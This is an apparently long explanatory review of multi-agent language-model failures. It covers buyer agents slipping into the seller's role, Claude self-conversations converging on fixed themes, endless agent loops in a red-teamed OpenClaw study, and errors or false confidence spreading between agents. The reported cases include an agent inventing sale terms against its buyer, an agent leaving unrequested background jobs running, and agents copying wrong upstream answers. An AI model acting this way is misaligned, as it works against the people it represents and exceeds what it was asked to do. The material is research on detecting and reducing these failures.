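Other reversals are harder to explain as clumsy bargaining. An agent running on o3 at high effort was supposed to buy lithium-ion battery cells. The supplier's agent replied that its catalogue had no details on them and offered general guidance. The buyer's agent then wrote a formal proposal to *sell* 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, with delivery within 25 days. Since its task was to buy, it must have made these terms up. If the supplier's agent had accepted them, a real company could have been left unsure who owed what to whom.

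### Whether echoing cost the customer anything

Shekkizhar and colleagues say that echoing leaves one side with worse terms, and they report that the value of deals varied widely within a single set-up. But they do not compare deals from conversations with and without echoing, so they have not measured any loss caused by echoing itself.

The transcripts give mixed evidence on whether the reversal leads to poor results. In the hotel conversation, the customer booked a room with Wi-Fi and late checkout for $160. The sample scoring formula for the customer's agent awards a point for every dollar below $150, deducts one for every dollar above it, and adds five points for Wi-Fi and three for late checkout, so the booking scores −10 + 5 + 3 = −2. Without late checkout, the room would have cost $140 and scored 10 + 5 = 15. If that run used the sample formula, the customer did badly. But the agent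 may have asked for late checkout while it was still acting as a buyer, in which case the reversal did not cause the poor result.

In the car sale, the reversal came with a lower price. In another hotel conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro, acting as the customer, booked a room for $140 after the hotel's agent had first proposed $145. It took on the hotel's role only after the booking was confirmed, writing "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and adding that the hotel looked forward to welcoming him. The reversal therefore could not have changed the price.

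Researchers could measure the loss with little new data, because every agent in the sales settings already has a scoring formula. They could score all the deals, compare those with and without echoing within the same pairing and setting, and separate the cases where echoing began before the two sides had agreed on terms. A difference in scores might still have another cause. For example, hard negotiations probably last longer, which gives an agent more chances to start echoing.

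### Stronger prompts

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether a clearer description of the role would reduce echoing. The shortest prompt identified the model as a customer agent and added little else. A longer version instructed it to act as someone who needs accommodation and is comparing options. The most explicit version added that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations across the three versions. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed, with some improvement.

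Gemini-2.5-Flash still echoed about as often with the explicit version of the instructions, in which the agent is booking a room for itself. This partly answers a possible objection that "customer agent" sounds like a job in customer service, so the model was following its instructions as it understood them.

The objection still partly holds, however. All three versions begin by calling the model a customer agent, but the rest of the prompt, which they share, includes lines that fit a seller better than a buyer. One line gives the customer's agent "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", as hotel staff would have, and the hotel's own prompt contains a very similar line. Another promises a commission. The shared text also describes the agent as booking on behalf of a human, which contradicts the statement that the room is for the agent itself. Adding a clarification to this prompt did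 little for the worst-affected model, but the experiment did not test a prompt written from scratch for a hotel guest, without the seller's lines.

### Reminders that backfired and a form that helped

Another attempted remedy repeated the role instruction every few turns. The program added the instruction to the agent's latest message in the stored history, under a heading about reasserting its identity. The agent then started to produce this heading itself. One customer's agent told the hotel's agent that its reservation was confirmed, asked whether it needed more help, and ended with the heading and the words "You are a customer agent."

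This failure probably had more to do with where the program put the reminder than with reminders in general. The program added it to the end of the agent's own past messages, and a language model tends to continue the patterns in its context. Shekkizhar and colleagues give examples of the failure but no echoing rate for it.

The most successful remedy requires the agent to write each reply in two fields, first a brief description of its role and then the message. The program passes only the message to the partner. Since a model writes its output in order, the role description is probably the most recent text in its context when it starts the message. With this format, echoing fell to about 9% across 24 pairings that used GPT and Sonnet models.

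Comparing that figure with the overall averages of 32.8% and 37.7% overstates the improvement. Shekkizhar and colleagues could not test the Gemini models this way because those models failed to combine tools with the required format, and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest echoing rate of all. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 already echoed in no more than 13% and 10% of conversations without the format, so most of the improvement must have come from models with more room to improve, such as GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.

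### Relabelling the history

Luo and Laban relabel each line of the history as SELF or PARTNER, depending on which agent is about to write. They leave the text and order of the lines unchanged.

Suppose a client agent writes that financial planning is overwhelming, and a listener agent suggests starting with some goals. On the client's turn, the program labels the client's line SELF and the listener's suggestion PARTNER. It swaps the labels on the listener's turn. With more than two agents, the program can label each of the others as a separate partner.

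An agent can take over its partner's role when both agents read a shared transcript with fixed speaker labels. If the transcript always labels the listener's lines "assistant", the client's model sees the listener's advice under the label that normally marks its own words, and may continue giving advice. In one conversation with such a transcript, the client said it was overwhelmed by financial planning, and the listener made a suggestion. In its next message, the client asked the listener, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

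To test the method, Luo and Laban kept the personas, models and schedule the same, removed randomness from the models' choice of words as far as possible, and changed only the way the history was built. The human checkers, who found no echoing in any relabelled conversation, also read a random sample of 50 conversations with the shared transcript for each pairing. These are the echoing rates they found there:

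| Client model | With GPT-4o-mini as listener | With DeepSeek-V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

The drop to zero calls for some caution because it depends on human checkers rejecting every flag raised by the model that Luo and Laban used as a judge. The judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations. With the shared transcript, people agreed with about 97% of the same judge's flags, so it is odd that none held up after relabelling. The checkers could not see the judge's labels, but the paper does not mention hiding from them which kind of history each conversation had used.

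Relabelling had a much smaller effect on the rest of the client's persona. In separate calls before and during each conversation, Luo and Laban asked the client what values guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. They turned each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how far it had moved from the original answer on a scale from 0 to 2. Relabelling reduced this drift by 0.006 to 0.042 on average. One of the nine comparisons, DeepSeek's answers about motivation, showed no reliable difference. Relabelling seems to help a model keep track of who is speaking more than it helps it stay in character.

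It might not have prevented the reversals in the sales experiments, where each agent already had its own version of the history. The code Shekkizhar and colleagues published for the reminders that backfired supports this reading. It finds the last message marked "assistant" in an agent's history and adds that agent's role to it, which makes sense only if each agent's own messages are marked that way.

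The remaining difference is that SELF and PARTNER indicate only who is speaking, whereas "assistant" and "user" come with associations from training. Rerunning the hotel setting with neutral labels would show how much those associations matter.

### Why agents change roles

Shekkizhar and colleagues think the main cause is training, which almost always puts the model in the serving role. In all three sales settings, customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents. GPT-4o played both roles, and as a car buyer it echoed in more than half of its conversations, so the role seems to matter as well as the model. But the researchers chose the three sellers partly because those agents echoed little, which exaggerates the difference between customers and sellers. A fairer comparison would have the same two models swap roles.

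If training is the cause, the name "echoing" may be slightly misleading, because it suggests that an agent copies its partner. In a sale, the seller's role is to serve, so a customer's agent would sound the same whether it was copying the seller's agent or falling back on its usual manner. If copying were the only cause, sellers' agents should start to talk like customers about as often as the reverse, and they don't seem to. Some copying clearly happens, though. The agent that wrote "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" was repeating, almost word for word, what the hotel's agent had just told it. Pairing a customer's agent with a partner who doesn't serve anyone, such as another guest who wants to swap rooms, could show which explanation fits. The agent would talk like a guest if it were copying, and offer to help if it were falling back on its training.

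Training as an assistant cannot fully explain echoing, because all the models in the study had this training and their echoing rates still ranged from 5% to 70%. Acting for a patient is also as unfamiliar to a model as acting for a buyer, yet GPT-4o never echoed when it acted for a patient. Details of each model's training, or the setting, must also matter.

Another explanation is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues proposed that attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh the parts of its context against each other, gives the prompt a smaller share over time. The late onset of echoing fits this idea, but these conversations rarely lasted more than ten turns, and the early slips of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 don't fit it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, tested a Claude Opus 4.5 agent that had no partner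 agent. Its persona held in all 20 sessions when the system prompt came with every turn, but failed in 37 of 40 when the prompt came only at the start. Failure was no more likely after fifteen routine exchanges than after one.

A model may also infer its role from the conversation and give that inference more weight than its instructions. An o3 buyer's reasoning for one supplier-style proposal includes the words "As a customer agent, I want to ensure our conversation feels natural." The model stated its role and then acted against it, although such text is an uncertain guide to what drives a model. Luo and Laban provide better evidence, because they changed only the speaker labels and human-confirmed echoing disappeared. This shows that confusing labels can be enough to make models change roles. It doesn't explain the reversals in the sales experiments, where the agents apparently had consistent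 labels.

Finally, the two agents may push each other further out of role. In the experiment with shared transcripts, when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the client, echoing occurred in 12% of conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the listener and 41% with another copy of DeepSeek as the listener. In the sales transcripts, partners tended to go along with a reversal, as the dealer's agent did when it started the paperwork. Neither observation shows that the drift grows as it passes back and forth. In the sales experiments, conversations with echoing lasted on average only about two turns after the first clear slip, which leaves little time for the drift to build up, though smaller shifts could have accumulated earlier without the judge noticing. Replacing one agent's replies with fixed messages that stay in role would show how much of the failure depends on a responsive partner.

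The evidence suggests that training determines which role a model slips into, while the labels, the setting and the partner affect whether it slips at all. This would explain why changing the context can greatly reduce echoing in some set-ups but do almost nothing for a model like Gemini-2.5-Flash. Direct evidence for training's effect is still thin, because nobody in these studies trained a model to play a customer and then measured whether it echoed less.

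### When to remind a newer model of its role

The sales experiments used models that are now at least a year old. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from Leins and colleagues, who tested whether GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 keep up a character over a long conversation. They did not measure role reversal, so their results don't show whether these models echo less than the older ones.

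Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the friend, who listened and asked questions. After every four messages, all four models rated how strongly the student's latest messages showed 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages.

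Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder. Unlike the reminders that backfired in the hotel, these appeared in a separate message that the partner never saw, and the program removed them after one reply. Repeating the full character description slowed the character's decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence note telling the model to remember its persona slowed it by 22–27%.

Leins and colleagues also tested whether it helps to send reminders only when they are needed. On the fixed schedule, the model received three reminders at set points. On the other, it received one only when the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Over the whole conversation, waiting made no reliable difference. It also didn't reduce the number of reminders, because the models drifted so often that they typically received four or five. Leins and colleagues point out that such a trigger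 is always late, because the program can respond only after the drift becomes visible.

A reminder's effect also seems to wear off quickly. On the fixed schedule, average scores fell by about five points over each four-message stretch without a reminder and hardly changed over stretches with one. Part of this difference comes from the steep drop at the start of every conversation, before the first reminder. When Leins and colleagues gave five fixed reminders instead of three, the overall decline was only slightly smaller.

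Reminders that specified what to fix had by far the largest effect, slowing the decline by 87%. A separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences of advice, such as to let more restlessness show in the current situation. But the advice was based on the same 18 symptoms used to calculate the final score, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the questionnaire. Leins and colleagues also tested this advice only when reminders were triggered by drift, so it is hard to tell how much the content contributed on its own.

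Drift is harder to correct in time when an agent spends money than when it simulates a student. A simulated student that seems too organised for four messages can be restless again in the fifth, but a customer's agent may slip only once, in the message that closes the deal. For an agent that spends money, a role statement with every reply is therefore probably safer than a monitor that responds only after signs of drift appear.

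## Conversations that converge on a fixed pattern or fail to end

Most conversations in the sales experiments ended within about ten turns because the agents had a deal to close. Two agents that have no task, or have finished theirs, may keep talking. Their conversation can settle into a pattern nobody asked for, or continue long after it has stopped being useful. These two failures often occur together, but a remedy for one may not fix the other.

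### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

The best-known example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the safety report released with the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them little more than an invitation such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or stretches of empty space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a pattern that conversations settle into from many different starting points. Anthropic reports that it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

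Two hundred conversations of 30 turns each used similar words. "Consciousness" appeared 96 times in the average transcript, and "eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99% of transcripts. The extreme endings varied more. Only 16.5% of transcripts contained spiral emoji, though one contained 2,725 of them.

Later accounts tend to inflate the finding. Anthropic estimated that 90–100% of conversations turned to consciousness and that "most" reached the spiritual stage. Ko and Geiping apply the figure of 90% or more to the whole progression, and the forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* puts the share of conversations that reach the bliss state at roughly 100%.

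Claude Opus 4 also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. One of these interactions began with plans for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency and ended in short lines about a gateless gate. The drift is far more likely when the prompt is open-ended.

### What later Claude models talk about

Anthropic reported its first follow-up in the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1. An auditor model held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Spiritual statements were rare, and Anthropic saw no clear change between models. These were not self-conversations, so they don't show how two copies of Opus 4.1 would behave with each other.

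The next comparison is more informative. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of seven models. The notes give the most common main topic for five of them:

| Model | Most common main topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
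| Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Performativity presumably refers to whether the models' words are sincere or a performance. Opus 4's 35% need not conflict with the earlier 90–100%, since nearly every conversation can touch on consciousness while only about a third make it their main subject.

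The newer models still converge, but on different subjects. *Section 7* of the same notes reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, rather than in emoji or bliss. A developer who checked only for spiritual language would conclude that the problem had gone away.

### Why the copies converge

The usual explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to the writer Scott Alexander, is amplification. Each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the increases compound, as in the invented example of two drifting agents. At the rate of 10% a turn in that example, a tendency too slight to notice in a single reply would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns.

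Amplification explains why a tendency grows, but not why conversations move towards cosmic unity rather than football, since the arithmetic is the same for both. Some tendencies also don't grow. When Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model discuss a controversial topic without assigning sides, the models settled at their own typical levels of support and did not become steadily more extreme.

Training could determine which pattern a conversation converges on. Ko and Geiping discuss the view that the assistant character is only loosely defined and, without a human partner, falls back on whatever training reinforced most. This fits the differences between Claude models, which had different training. It is also compatible with amplification, which would explain how the tendencies reinforced in training grow during a conversation.

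Text generation can produce loops without any conversation. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models repeatedly paraphrased a passage and ended up alternating between two versions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to next-word prediction reinforcing itself. The long runs of spirals look like the same process, though the earlier philosophical stage does not.

A more speculative explanation is that the model prefers the blissful state and steers towards it, but the copies' behaviour suggests otherwise. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it described them as positive and joyous, with the caveat that it may not have experiences at all. This is weak evidence of a preference, because a model can describe many things as joyous when asked. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed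 consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. This is better evidence, because a model that was steering towards bliss would probably have stayed for that stage.

The early exits also suggest that part of the pattern may arise because the agents try to end the conversation but the program makes them continue. In the standard set-up, each copy has to write something on every turn, even when it has nothing to add. In one transcript, a copy wrote "[Silence]", the other answered "[Perfect stillness]", and the exchange went on. An experiment could check this by making two agents continue for another 30 turns after they finish an ordinary task, such as a hotel booking. If they also ended in blessings and stillness, the forced continuation would explain much of the effect. Ko and Geiping, citing *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish,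 describe the phenomenon as poorly understood, and no one has directly tested any of these explanations.

### Measuring where a model ends up

Ko and Geiping use their 20-turn debates to look for attractors in a more controlled setting and across several developers' models. Each debate opens with a neutral statement. One agent has instructions to support it and the other to oppose it, and each has reasons for its side. They use the term "self-play" for a debate between two copies of the same model.

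The analysis treats the 384 numbers for each message as a point, with similar messages close together, and subtracts the average point for each topic. Without this step, two debates about the same policy would look alike simply because they share vocabulary. The last message of a debate is its endpoint, and the endpoints of a model's debates with itself, across all topics, mark out that model's region.

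To see whether the regions are distinct, they calculate a separation score for each model. If *W*(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their own centre, and *d*²(A,B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, the score is

*S*(A) = *d*²(A,B) / *W*(A)

where B is the nearest other model. Ko and Geiping interpret a value above 1 as separation, and all eight models in their table pass.

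But no model can fail this test. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance *D*² between their centres. Substituting this gives

*S*(A) = 1 + (*W*(B) + *D*²) / *W*(A)

which cannot fall below 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The actual scores are 4.08 for Gemini Flash, 2.39 for Qwen 3.5, 2.31 for Claude Haiku and 2.05 for GPT-4o mini, while Claude Opus, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron score between 1.50 and 1.84. A score below 2 means that the model's endpoints are more scattered than its neighbour's and that the neighbour's centre lies within that scatter. For half of the models, then, the score doesn't show a separate region.

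Ko and Geiping's better evidence is that debates between different pairs of copies start close together and move apart turn by turn. When the researchers repeated some debates three times, the models returned to similar areas. The models also separated when both copies were neutral discussants, so the assigned sides did not cause the pattern.

### Which models pull and which yield

Ko and Geiping use the self-play endpoints to measure how much a partner changes where a model ends up. They draw a line from model A's self-play endpoint on a topic to model B's, and find how far along it A ends up when it debates B. A value of 0 means A finished level with its usual endpoint, and 1 means it moved all the way to B's. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27, Gemini Flash 0.54, Nemotron 0.59 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67.

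Subtracting one partner's value from the other's shows which model influenced the other more. Haiku had more influence than each of its five partners, by 0.54 against Nemotron and 0.51 against GPT-4o mini, but by only 0.04 against Qwen 3.5. The results list the Qwen–Grok pair once in each order, with Qwen ahead by 0.23 and 0.26, so the measure seems fairly repeatable. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is the most easily influenced model is weaker than its average suggests, because the listed results pair it only with GPT-4o mini.

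Chance can also look like influence here. The line to B starts from A's self-play endpoint. If that endpoint was untypical of A, the line leads partly back towards A's usual style, so a new debate would probably move in that direction even if B had no effect. Ko and Geiping reduce this problem by averaging the endpoints for each topic, but models whose endings vary a lot will still tend to look more easily influenced than they are.

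A simpler comparison avoids the bias. Across 17 pairings, when two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The gap shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and didn't shrink at all for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. The models also moved away from the line between their self-play endpoints, by about 0.7 to 0.9 of its length. Some of that movement is ordinary variation between debates, but it still means that one can't predict a mixed conversation just by averaging the two models' habits.

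To connect these distances to behaviour, Ko and Geiping had another language model rate every message for eight traits. Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the debate itself, and the next highest, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.12. In one debate Haiku wrote, "The conversation was real and constrained." Haiku's partners shifted towards this habit, while the partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite shifted towards flattery.

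Haiku showed the same tendency in Anthropic's open-ended conversations, where its most common topic was the conversation itself. The two groups used different tasks and measures, so their agreement is some of the best evidence that a model keeps its own tendency across settings.

The agents' positions on the topic, recorded by questionnaire after each turn, followed no single pattern. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers whichever side they had. Grok stayed strongly supportive. Some GPT agents instructed to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, which would matter a good deal if they were representing someone in a dispute.

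### What 20 turns can establish

In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. Ko and Geiping use the word by analogy, and their evidence covers only part of this definition. Their twenty topics and two kinds of role provide a range of starting points, though all the conversations are about public controversies. They did not disturb a settled conversation to see whether it returned to the same pattern. A tester could insert a message on another subject at turn 15 and follow the next ten turns.

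The conversations may not have settled before they ended. The program stopped them at turn 20, or at turn ten for Claude Opus because of cost. When Opus 4 talked to itself, the conversations moved through consciousness, gratitude and spirituality within 30 turns, so a researcher who stopped after ten might have mistaken philosophical discussion for the final state. Drift in the τ-bench experiments did level off, but those runs were also short.

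A model's region might also reflect its ordinary writing style. Every model starts from the same opening statement, and its habits could become more visible as the conversation moves away from that opening, without any influence from the partner. Having each model write 20 successive passages on a topic by itself would test this. If the passages ended in the same region as in self-play, a test of a single model could find the pattern too, although the shifts in mixed pairs would still require a partner.

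### Why agents keep replying

A conversation can go on too long without converging on anything. The simplest cause is the program that connects the agents. It calls a model whenever a message arrives, and the model has to reply unless someone has given it another option. A final "thanks", which people would leave unanswered, therefore triggers another message, often one asking whether there is anything else.

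AI agents lack a person's reasons for leaving a conversation, and their owners pay for the extra messages. When the agents have different owners, the owners may not have specified which agent should end the conversation.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe a failure of this kind that occurred with only one agent. They told the agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered. The instruction didn't specify when an email was finished. They fixed the problem by restricting the agent to unread mail.

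### An exchange in a live laboratory

The study ran for two weeks in February 2026 and used six agents built on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, tools, lasting memory and a scheduler. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, where it could run commands, install programs and edit its instructions. The agents also had email accounts and could talk with people and each other on Discord, a chat service.

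Twenty AI researchers then tried to make the agents fail. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of what can go wrong and did not estimate how often it does. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. The study therefore shows that these failures are possible in a loosely protected system, but it provides little evidence of how common they would be in a business.

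An earlier false alarm prompted the experiment on endless conversations. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been keeping the exchange going by stepping in every few messages.

The researchers then tried to cause a loop in four ways. In the first, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, Ash had to keep updating a file while monitoring it. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running.

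In the third attempt, Ash and another agent, Flux, were supposed to compare notes, but Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed second Flux. Ash identified the mistake but did not step in, and Flux sorted it out after about six minutes. As in Luo and Laban's experiments with speaker labels, Flux had lost track of who had written what.

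For the fourth attempt, a researcher told both agents to answer each of the other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so every message required a reply. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a reusable skill.

Shapira and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how long this lasted. In the February version of the paper, they reported at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. In the version on the project's website, they give approximately one hour on 8 February, after which the agents shut down their own relay jobs. The *Agents of Chaos* website has a page of corrections that came from checking the paper against its logs.

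The one-hour figure is more plausible than the nine-day one, which is probably wrong. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens would be about 280 an hour, or roughly 200 words, which is very slow for two agents that were supposed to answer every message. Over one hour, it would be 1,000 a minute, a normal pace for such models.

The corrected result is weaker evidence of endless conversation, since a person ordered the exchange and the agents ended it. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely used the scheduler unless someone told them to, and usually asked their owners for instructions. The background programs are more worrying, because a routine request left them running on the owner's computer though nobody had asked for them to be permanent. Other work that Shapira and colleagues review found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks, so this case isn't the only evidence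 of the general problem.

### Turn limits

A turn limit is the most dependable way to end a conversation because it works whether or not the agents choose to stop, but it cuts off productive conversations as well as stuck ones. A limit of ten turns would have stopped Opus 4 before most of the spiritual exchanges, but it would also end a slow negotiation that needed only a few more turns to reach agreement.

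Turns are also a poor measure of cost. In the hotel experiment, each side could take twelve turns and make up to ten calls to the model in each, so a conversation that looks short could include 240 calls. A budget for tokens or money limits the expense more directly. Neither limit helps much if an agent can open a new conversation as soon as the old one closes, so the limit should apply to the pair of agents or to the task.

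### Tools for ending a conversation

An exit tool lets agents judge for themselves when to end a conversation, and it kept most of Opus 4's self-conversations from reaching the spiritual stage. Anthropic also tested such a tool with 850 simulated users, and the model used it selectively. It was most likely to leave early when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help violating someone's privacy, and least likely during coding, legal questions and explanations of concepts.

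Without such a tool, an agent's decision to stop has no effect. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher pressed Ash about a breach of privacy until it agreed to leave the server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who addressed it. OpenClaw already partly solves this problem in its scheduled check-ins, where an agent with nothing to report sends a fixed phrase that the software discards. The same option in ordinary conversation would let an agent stay silent.

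An exchange can continue even after an agent uses a tool to end it. Anthropic lets Claude end some conversations in its chat service. The user then cannot add messages to that conversation, but can immediately open a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. These options suit the feature's purpose, because Anthropic introduced it in case the model has welfare that distressing conversations could harm. However, a program acting as the user could restart the exchange within seconds.

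Two agents with exit tools also need a rule for when they disagree about ending the conversation. If either can end it alone, an agent can leave before its partner has confirmed a price. Requiring both to agree lets an agent that keeps asking questions prolong the conversation indefinitely. For a purchase, a reasonable compromise would be to let either agent leave but treat the deal as void unless both had confirmed it.

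### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that looks for signs that a conversation is finished or stuck. Luo and Laban's version looked for a polite ending, so it would miss two agents that never say goodbye. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) describes a detector that looks for a lack of progress instead. In the paper's simulation, an agent on a financial company's website tries to persuade a visitor, also played by a model, to contact an adviser. The visitor reports its resistance on a scale from 1 to 5. If the number stays the same for three or more turns, the program changes the sales approach or ends the conversation.

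The visitor's resistance score is a questionable signal. A person may need several turns to think without becoming any more or less willing, and a model's report of its own resistance may not match what it does next. The program also limits which scores the visitor may give on each turn, so it partly determines the value its detector reads. Liss and colleagues report that 78.1% of simulated visitors contacted an adviser under the full system, compared with 46.1% under a plain prompt. That gain comes from the whole system, and they attribute most of it to the choice of sales approach, so it does not show that the stopping rule works.

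Repetition would sometimes be an easier signal. Software could catch 2,725 spiral emoji by comparing each message with the last few, but it would have more trouble with Mythos Preview's coherent loops, in which the wording may keep changing while the conversation makes no progress. It could also wrongly flag two agents haggling in small steps, because their messages might differ only in the price.

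Ash and Flux would pass most tests of progress because they were producing new text and even a working file, but none of it had anything to do with what their owner wanted. A useful detector would therefore have to compare the conversation with the assigned task, for instance by checking whether a booking had moved forward in the last five turns. For open-ended work, where nobody can list the steps in advance, a spending limit and occasional checks by a person are probably more reliable.

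The rule that ends the conversation should also cancel any jobs the agents set up during it. Flux had scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, and such a task could restart the exchange as soon as another message arrived.

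## How errors and false agreement spread between agents

Two agents can stay in their roles, finish on time and still agree on something false. The risk is greatest when agents work in a chain or a team, because each one builds on what another has written.

Suppose a company uses several agents to plan a business trip. One finds an old review online and writes that a hotel probably has parking. Another enters "parking: yes" in a table. Two more read the table, and each recommends the hotel partly because guests can park there. The agent that makes the booking now has three sources that agree about the parking, all based on the same old review.

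### How a guess loses its doubt

Part of the problem is the format in which agents hand over their work. A search query or a field in a table shows which option an agent chose but not how close the choice was. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain decision looks settled to the agent that receives it. In their tests, receiving models were less overconfident when the result came with a signal of the sender's uncertainty. The researchers would prefer to pass on some of the sender's internal numbers, but they tested how well these preserve uncertainty only on Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, and many commercial models don't give users access to such numbers. Any agent can send a written note about its confidence, though the note carries less information.

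Agents that write full sentences can keep the doubt, but it tends to weaken as they paraphrase each other. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives an example from medical reports in which "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change is small enough that a reader comparing consecutive versions might accept it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured what information survives a much longer chain. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each, and the agent at each step saw only the previous message. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared.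 Asking for a final version for a human reader restored almost none of what was lost. Yet people who read texts from the end of such chains found them more credible than the originals.

In the chains, texts that began with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence. A guess therefore probably gained confidence and a firm finding probably lost some, so the receiver has trouble telling them apart.

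The instructions agents receive also affect how accurately they pass on information. An earlier experiment of this kind had, in effect, told agents to be "as accurate as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran it with and without that instruction and concluded that the original's high fidelity came largely from the instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara's request for "the important parts" may likewise have encouraged the model to drop qualifications. Asking agents to preserve doubts and sources is therefore an easy first step.

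### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

An agent with good evidence of its own should be able to ignore a bad message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, could do this. Each model answered questions from evidence such as text passages or a database layout, with and without a message from another agent.

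The models could answer 2,667 of the questions correctly by themselves. With the message added, they got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and one combination of model and benchmark reached 32%. The average understates the effect of a wrong message, because the message was right for many of the 2,667 questions. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers checked, the model gave the same wrong answer as the message, which copying explains much better than general confusion does.

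Several obvious remedies did little. Labelling the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference, nor did telling the model to prioritize its evidence. Letting the model answer before it saw the message didn't protect it either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a message's claimed source changes how much weight models give it, so labels may matter in other settings. Pointing out the exact error helped most in Gong and colleagues' tests, but a system that can do that could often correct the error itself.

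Deleting suspicious messages can lower accuracy, because messages often help a model that would otherwise be wrong. Removing wrong messages raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points, depending on the benchmark, while removing correct ones lowered it by 21 to 25. For a filter to avoid lowering accuracy overall, about 66% of the messages it flagged would have to be wrong on a database benchmark, and about 94% on a reading benchmark.

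A group can influence an agent more than a single message can. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 17.6% of factual questions wrongly when alone and 41.6% under one form of group influence. Every model tested made more errors in a group.

### Why three agents may be only one witness

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has read the audited accounts, one has payment data from the firm's banks, and one has interviewed suppliers. In the second, all three have read the same credit-rating report, so the group has three votes but only one source.

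Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers are equally likely at first. A report on the question is right 80% of the time, and an agent reads a report correctly 90% of the time. Suppose also that all the agents answer yes.

| Agents that answer yes | Chance that yes is correct |
|---|---|
| One agent | 74% |
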